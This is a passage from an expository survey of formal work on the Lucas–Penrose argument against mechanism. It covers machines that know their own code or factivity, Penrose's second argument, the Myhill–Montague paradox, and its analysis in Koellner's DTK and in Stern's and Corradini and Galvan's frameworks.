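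With these changes, the theory no longer needs axioms that equate different stages, so the relabelling only has to preserve order. Knowledge then collapses at ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. Any finite set of stages before ω·n has infinitely many free places between it and ω·n, so a proof's later stages can move down into those places.

Alexander keeps known factivity in full, which is surprising because factivity is the only axiom for which Carlson needed the advanced methods. Reinhardt's refutation of the super strong thesis uses neither of the principles that Alexander gives up, so it also applies to this knower, which can know that it is factive and that it is some machine but cannot know which machine it is. A reader can accept both results while doubting that knowing something always implies knowing that one knows it.

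### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander also proved a converse in *A machine that knows its own code*: a machine can know exactly which machine it is if it need not know that it is factive.

1. For each number n, write down a theory Σ(n). It contains the axioms of EA except factivity, along with axioms stating that the knower knows exactly what machine n lists. It also contains the axiom that the knower knows φ, for each φ among its axioms.
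2. For most numbers n this description is wrong, because machine n lists something else. But some machine does list what Σ(n) proves, and a program can compute that machine's number, f(n), from n.
3. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about programs that refer to themselves, gives a number n for which machines n and f(n) list the same things. For this n, machine n lists exactly what Σ(n) proves.
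4. Count a sentence as known when Σ(n) proves it. The axioms about machine n are then true by the choice of n. The other axioms are true for much the same reasons as in the earlier models. No circle arises, because no axiom states that whatever the knower knows is true.
5. Since all the axioms of Σ(n) are true, so is everything it proves. The knower therefore knows only truths.

By Reinhardt's argument, this knower cannot know that it is factive. It does not even know that it will never know 0 = 1. Because it knows that its knowledge is exactly what machine n lists, knowing that it will never know 0 = 1 would amount to Σ(n) proving its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. The knower in the model for the weak thesis could know that it would never know 0 = 1 because it did not know which machine it was.

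A theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955 implies that this knower knows "if I know φ, then φ is true" only when it already knows φ. It can therefore vouch for the sentences it has proved, but not for its methods in general.

The table shows which combinations are possible.

| What the knower knows about its code | Does it know that it is factive? | Consistent? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though it is a machine | Yes | Yes | Reinhardt |
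| That it has some code | Yes | Yes | Carlson |
| Exactly which code it has | Yes | No | Reinhardt |
| Exactly which code it has | No | Yes | Alexander |

### Several machines

Alexander's 2013 dissertation and *Self-referential theories* extend these results to machines that know things about one another. Two machines, A and B, cannot each know both the other's code and the other's factivity. If they did, A could run B's program and see it list the sentences that describe A's code. Since A knows that B is factive, A would then know its own code, and it could learn of its own factivity in the same way. But by Reinhardt's result, no machine can know both its own code and its own factivity.

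One way to avoid such loops is to arrange the machines in an order and let each know both facts only about the machines below it. Alexander requires the order to be well-founded, which means that no chain of machines descends forever, and requires that a program can list which machines are below which. For any such order, there are factive machines of each of these two kinds:

- Every machine knows the exact code of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are factive.
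- Every machine knows the exact codes of the machines below it, knows that they and it are factive, and knows that every machine has some code.

With only one machine, the first kind is Alexander's machine that knows its own code, and the second is Carlson's knower. The proofs rely on well-foundedness because, to check that a machine is right about the factivity of the machines below it, one must already have shown that everything those machines know is true. An infinite descending chain would have no lowest machine to start from.

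A separate argument shows that the order must be well-founded if the machines also know arithmetic and some basic facts about computable ordinals, which are ordinals that a program can describe and that have numbers as notations. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose notations it recognizes. If machine A knows the code and the factivity of machine B, A can write a program that lists every notation B recognizes, and it knows that all of them are correct. From this program A can construct a notation for an ordinal at least as large as all of B's, so A ranks strictly higher than B. An endless descending chain of machines would therefore give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The argument also gives a new proof that no such machine knows both its own code and its own factivity, since it would have to rank higher than itself.

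Alexander also applied this work to artificial general intelligence, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019).

Without the facts about ordinals, the order need not be well-founded. Alexander proved that both kinds of machines still exist for some orders with endless descending chains. The proof is by contradiction and gives no example. If only well-founded orders worked, one could define "well-founded" for these orders using only arithmetic and a predicate for arithmetical truth, but logicians already knew that no such definition exists.

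## Koellner on Penrose's second argument

The axioms of EAT are not enough to refute mechanism, so an anti-mechanist needs further principles, such as those Penrose uses in his second argument. He gave the argument late in a long chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and most of the book's first critics missed it. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) called it the more interesting of the book's two arguments, and Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to commentators.

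### The argument in steps

Lucas's argument and Penrose's 1989 argument both require the mathematician to see that a formal system is correct. In Penrose's second argument, the mathematician only supposes that they are the system and works out what would follow. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly the sentences that I can know, and let G(F) be the Gödel sentence of F.

1. Suppose that I am F.
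2. Everything I know is true, so everything F proves is true.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, this axiom is true as well, so everything F′ proves is true.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. By Gödel's first theorem, G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. The steps so far prove a conditional: if I am F, then G(F′) is true. Since I have proved this conditional, I know it.
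6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I know, including the conditional.
7. F′ has all of F's theorems and also the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

F could be any formal system, so Penrose concludes that no machine matches the mathematician.

Reinhardt's refutation of the super strong thesis assumes that the knower knows which machine it is. Chalmers's version of Penrose's argument makes a similar assumption, "I know that I am F", but Penrose replied that the argument needs to assume only "I am F". The knower has to know only the conditional in step 5, which it can know without knowing whether it is F. If Penrose's argument worked, it would refute even the weak thesis.

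### Is mechanism to blame for the contradiction?

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in the argument, but came to suspect the assumption that we know we are consistent. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it, and I would also believe that I do not, so I would be inconsistent. I can follow this reasoning, and I am certain that I am consistent, so I conclude that I do not believe G. But that is equivalent to G, so I now believe G, and I am inconsistent. This reasoning does not assume that I am a machine. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may be consistent but cannot know it with certainty.

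The diagnosis seems right that the contradiction does not come from mechanism, but giving up knowledge of our own consistency is not the only way to avoid it. EA's language has no sentence like G, so EA is consistent even though its knower knows that it will never know 0 = 1.

Penrose replied that a system can trust itself if it only makes assertions of a limited kind. He considers P-sentences, which are assertions that a particular Turing machine will never halt. A being that asserted all the true P-sentences and no false ones could privately reflect that it is always right. Since "I do not believe G" is not a P-sentence, the being would never have to assert it. This shows that self-trust can be harmless, but it does not rescue the argument. The conditional in step 5 is about what I know, so it is not a P-sentence either, but step 6 needs F to prove it. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument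 and Paradox*, likewise finds that limiting the principles to arithmetical sentences breaks the argument at steps 3 and 5.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes a different objection to the standard Lucas–Penrose argument. It argues that the usual consistency sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that PA can verify its own consistency in a more modest sense. Even if that is right, Penrose's second argument is unaffected, because step 4 needs only that F′ cannot prove G(F′), and the paper accepts that a consistent system cannot prove the usual sentence.

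### Why truth and knowledge must apply to themselves

"I am F" means that, for every sentence, I know it if and only if F proves it. EA cannot express this claim, and EAT can express it only by using the truth predicate T. Step 3 then applies T to "I am F", which already contains T, and EAT forbids that. Step 5 similarly applies K to a sentence about K. Koellner concluded in his 2016 chapter that the argument needs type-free predicates for both truth and knowledge.

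With a type-free K, however, two principles that Penrose uses contradict each other. One is factivity, Kφ → φ. The other is the rule that if one has proved φ, one may conclude Kφ. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that no consistent theory with even a little arithmetic can have both for all sentences. The proof is short:

1. By Gödel's technique, construct a sentence δ equivalent to ¬Kδ, that is, "I do not know δ".
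2. If Kδ, then δ by factivity, and so ¬Kδ. Therefore ¬Kδ.
3. By the choice of δ, this proves δ.
4. By the rule, Kδ. This contradicts step 2.

EA has both principles and stays consistent because K attaches to sentences, whereas Gödel's technique needs a predicate of their code numbers.

So if Penrose's principles apply to every sentence, they are inconsistent and prove everything, including both that the mind is a machine and that it is not. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro found that the usual ways of restricting truth and knowledge either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

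### The system DTK

Koellner looked for a consistent theory in which one could at least state every step of Penrose's argument. He treated the paradoxes about knowledge as consequences of the paradoxes about truth, an approach that Stern developed independently. Factivity becomes "every sentence the knower knows is true", and a consistent theory of truth then prevents paradoxes about K too. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, credits Koellner as the first to examine the argument in this setting.

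For the theory of truth, Koellner chose DT, which Solomon Feferman published in 2008. DT has a predicate D for "is determinate", which applies to sentences that are either true or false. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the liar sentence is not. Koellner added K to obtain DTK. Its main principles, as Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, present them, are these:

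- Tφ → φ, for every sentence φ.
- φ → Tφ, but only if φ is determinate.
- Kφ → φ, for every sentence φ.
- If DTK proves φ and also proves that φ is determinate, then it proves Kφ.

The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬Tλ, shows why the restrictions matter. If λ were true, then λ would hold by the first principle, and so λ would not be true. Hence λ is not true, and since this is equivalent to λ, DTK proves λ. Without the restriction in the second principle, it would follow that λ is true, which is a contradiction. The restriction prevents the contradiction, but DTK still proves both λ and that λ is not true.

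DTK avoids the Myhill–Montague contradiction in the same way. It proves δ, the sentence "I do not know δ", but it does not prove that δ is determinate, so the last step of their proof fails.

### What Koellner proved

Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, identify the two moves that Koellner rejects. Step 3 goes from the supposition "I am F" to the claim that "I am F" is true, and step 5 goes from having proved the conditional to knowing it. Both moves require a determinate sentence. "I am F" is not determinate because it covers every sentence of the language, including the indeterminate ones, so the conditional that contains it is not determinate either.

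This leaves open whether some other argument would work. To find out, one can limit the question to arithmetic and ask whether a machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can know. The claim that one does is determinate, as is the claim that there are absolutely undecidable sentences of arithmetic. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction when it is stated in terms of these claims. But Koellner showed that, if DTK is correct about arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.

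Two extreme interpretations of K make this result less surprising. If the knower knows every arithmetical truth, as on Williamson's view, the first half of the disjunction is true and the second is false. If its arithmetical knowledge is exactly what some formal system proves, the first half is false and the second is true. The principles of DTK do not determine which interpretation is right. DTK's correctness about arithmetic matters for the second interpretation because the knower knows every arithmetical sentence that DTK proves, and it can know only truths.

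Koellner also showed that the result still holds under stronger principles for K. DTK offers a solution to the paradoxes, but it does not yield the proof against mechanism that Gödel had hoped for. According to Raatikainen's review of the 2016 collection, Koellner raised the further possibility that, on some interpretations, both halves of the disjunction are themselves absolutely undecidable.

### Would another theory of truth do better?

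DT is one of many type-free theories of truth, and logicians do not agree on which is best, so an anti-mechanist could object that Koellner picked the wrong one. Koellner thinks there are reasons to expect that no plausible change of theory would improve the argument, but he has not proved this for all theories. In the 2016 chapter he wrote that he would have liked to cover every type-free theory, but that the notion of such a theory is too open-ended. He therefore challenges the anti-mechanist to produce a well-motivated theory of truth that yields a convincing argument.

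Stern gives a more general reason to give up on Penrose's own argument. He examined a reconstruction based on Koellner's and found two gaps. Showing in step 3 that everything F′ proves is true requires truth to be closed under modus ponens, because F′ draws new conclusions from its axioms. The argument also requires truth to behave normally for arithmetic, so that 0 = 1 is not true. With these additions and the unrestricted principle φ → Tφ, every step is valid, but the principles are jointly inconsistent.

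The liar sentence λ shows why. If λ were not true, then λ would hold, and by φ → Tφ it would be true. So λ is true. Then "λ is true" is also true, and so is "if λ is true, then not-λ". By modus ponens inside the truth predicate, not-λ is true as well. Together, λ and not-λ imply 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 would also be true.

Without closure under modus ponens, the remaining principles are consistent, but Stern proved that they do not imply that the mind is not a machine. He also limited the principles for truth and knowledge to sentences without the truth predicate, and again found a contradiction. Stern's conclusion is stronger than Koellner's because it does not depend on choosing DT. It applies only to arguments that follow this reconstruction, so a different argument might still succeed.

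### An argument from the liar sentence

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, takes up Koellner's challenge with such an argument. It uses KF, a theory that Feferman based on Saul Kripke's account of truth and that the philosopher Tim Maudlin has defended as the right solution to the paradoxes. KF has the principle Tφ → φ, and in KF a disjunction is true only if at least one side is true. Stern adds that everything the knower knows is true, and then argues as follows:

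1. Suppose that the knower knows exactly what some formal system with classical logic proves.
2. Any such system proves "λ or not-λ", where λ is the liar sentence. So the knower knows it, and it is true.
3. Therefore λ is true or not-λ is true.
4. If λ is true, then not-λ, because λ states that it is not true. If not-λ is true, then not-λ by Tφ → φ. So not-λ holds either way.
5. But not-λ means that λ is true, and so λ holds. This is a contradiction.

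Therefore, no system with classical logic proves exactly what the knower knows. The argument is valid in KF and does not use the incompleteness theorems.

Stern does not find his own derivation convincing. In KF, "λ or not-λ" is provable but not true, so by KF's standard every formal system with classical logic proves something untrue. The debate about minds and machines assumes that proofs in a good formal system lead to truths, and Stern's derivation works only because KF violates that assumption. He thinks that any argument in classical logic that derives a contradiction from "I am F", without assuming that I know which system I am, will have to exploit the same kind of mismatch between proof and truth. KF also cannot prove that the conclusion is *true*. Under Maudlin's rules for assertion, one may assert that the mind is not a machine, but not that this is true.

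The first step is also open to challenge. Koellner requires only that a machine list what the knower knows, and does not assume that the list contains every truth of classical logic. A machine could therefore leave out "λ or not-λ", and the derivation would not start. Even if one accepts the derivation, the resulting difference does not favor the mind, because the machine proves a sentence that the knower does not know.

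### A machine that matches the mind in arithmetic

Corradini and Galvan try to save more of Penrose's reasoning. They limit "I am F" to arithmetic, so that it means "F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can know". This claim is determinate, and they argue that the two moves Koellner rejected then become legitimate. But the argument no longer establishes Penrose's conclusion, because the conditional in step 5 mentions knowledge. It is therefore not a sentence of arithmetic, and a system that matches the mind only in arithmetic need not prove it. They conclude that if a formal system matches the mind in arithmetic, the mind knows at least one sentence outside arithmetic that the system does not prove.

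Step 3 of this reasoning seems to have a gap. If F matches the mind in arithmetic, F's arithmetical theorems are true, but its theorems about knowledge might be false. F′ can combine those theorems with "I am F" to derive new arithmetical sentences, which might also be false. Stern's objection to limiting the principles to arithmetical sentences applies here. In Carlson's model, one machine lists everything the knower knows, including what the knower knows about its own knowledge, so the result cannot hold for knowers in general. It must depend on something specific to DTK or on a further assumption about F.

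Corradini and Galvan also derive the unrestricted claim that no formal system proves exactly what the mind knows. As with Stern's argument in KF, the conclusion is not determinate, so they cannot go on to prove that it is true. They therefore replace it with a determinate statement. For any formal system F, at least one of these holds:

- The mind knows a determinate sentence outside arithmetic that F does not prove.
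- The mind knows an arithmetical sentence that F does not prove.
- F proves an arithmetical sentence that the mind does not know.

Even if this is right, it shows only that mind and machine differ, not that the mind is superior. Penrose wanted to show that the mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, which would require the second possibility to hold for every F whose arithmetical theorems are true. In the first case, if the sentence F misses is Penrose's conditional, that sentence is about the knower's own knowledge, and missing it does not make F worse at arithmetic. In the third case, the machine may have proved a truth that the mind can never reach, or a falsehood, which would be no achievement.

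Corradini and Galvan add that in the third case the mind cannot know that F is consistent. Their proof relies on the false assumption that a consistent system proves only arithmetical truths. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a counterexample. By Gödel's second theorem, this system is consistent if PA is, so a mathematician who knows that PA is consistent can know that this system is too. Yet it proves a false sentence, which nobody can know.

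The claim becomes correct if one replaces "consistent" with "correct about arithmetic". If the mind knew that all of F's arithmetical theorems are true, it could come to know any one of them by running F until that theorem appeared. A mind therefore cannot know that a machine is correct about arithmetic if the machine proves arithmetical sentences that the mind cannot know.
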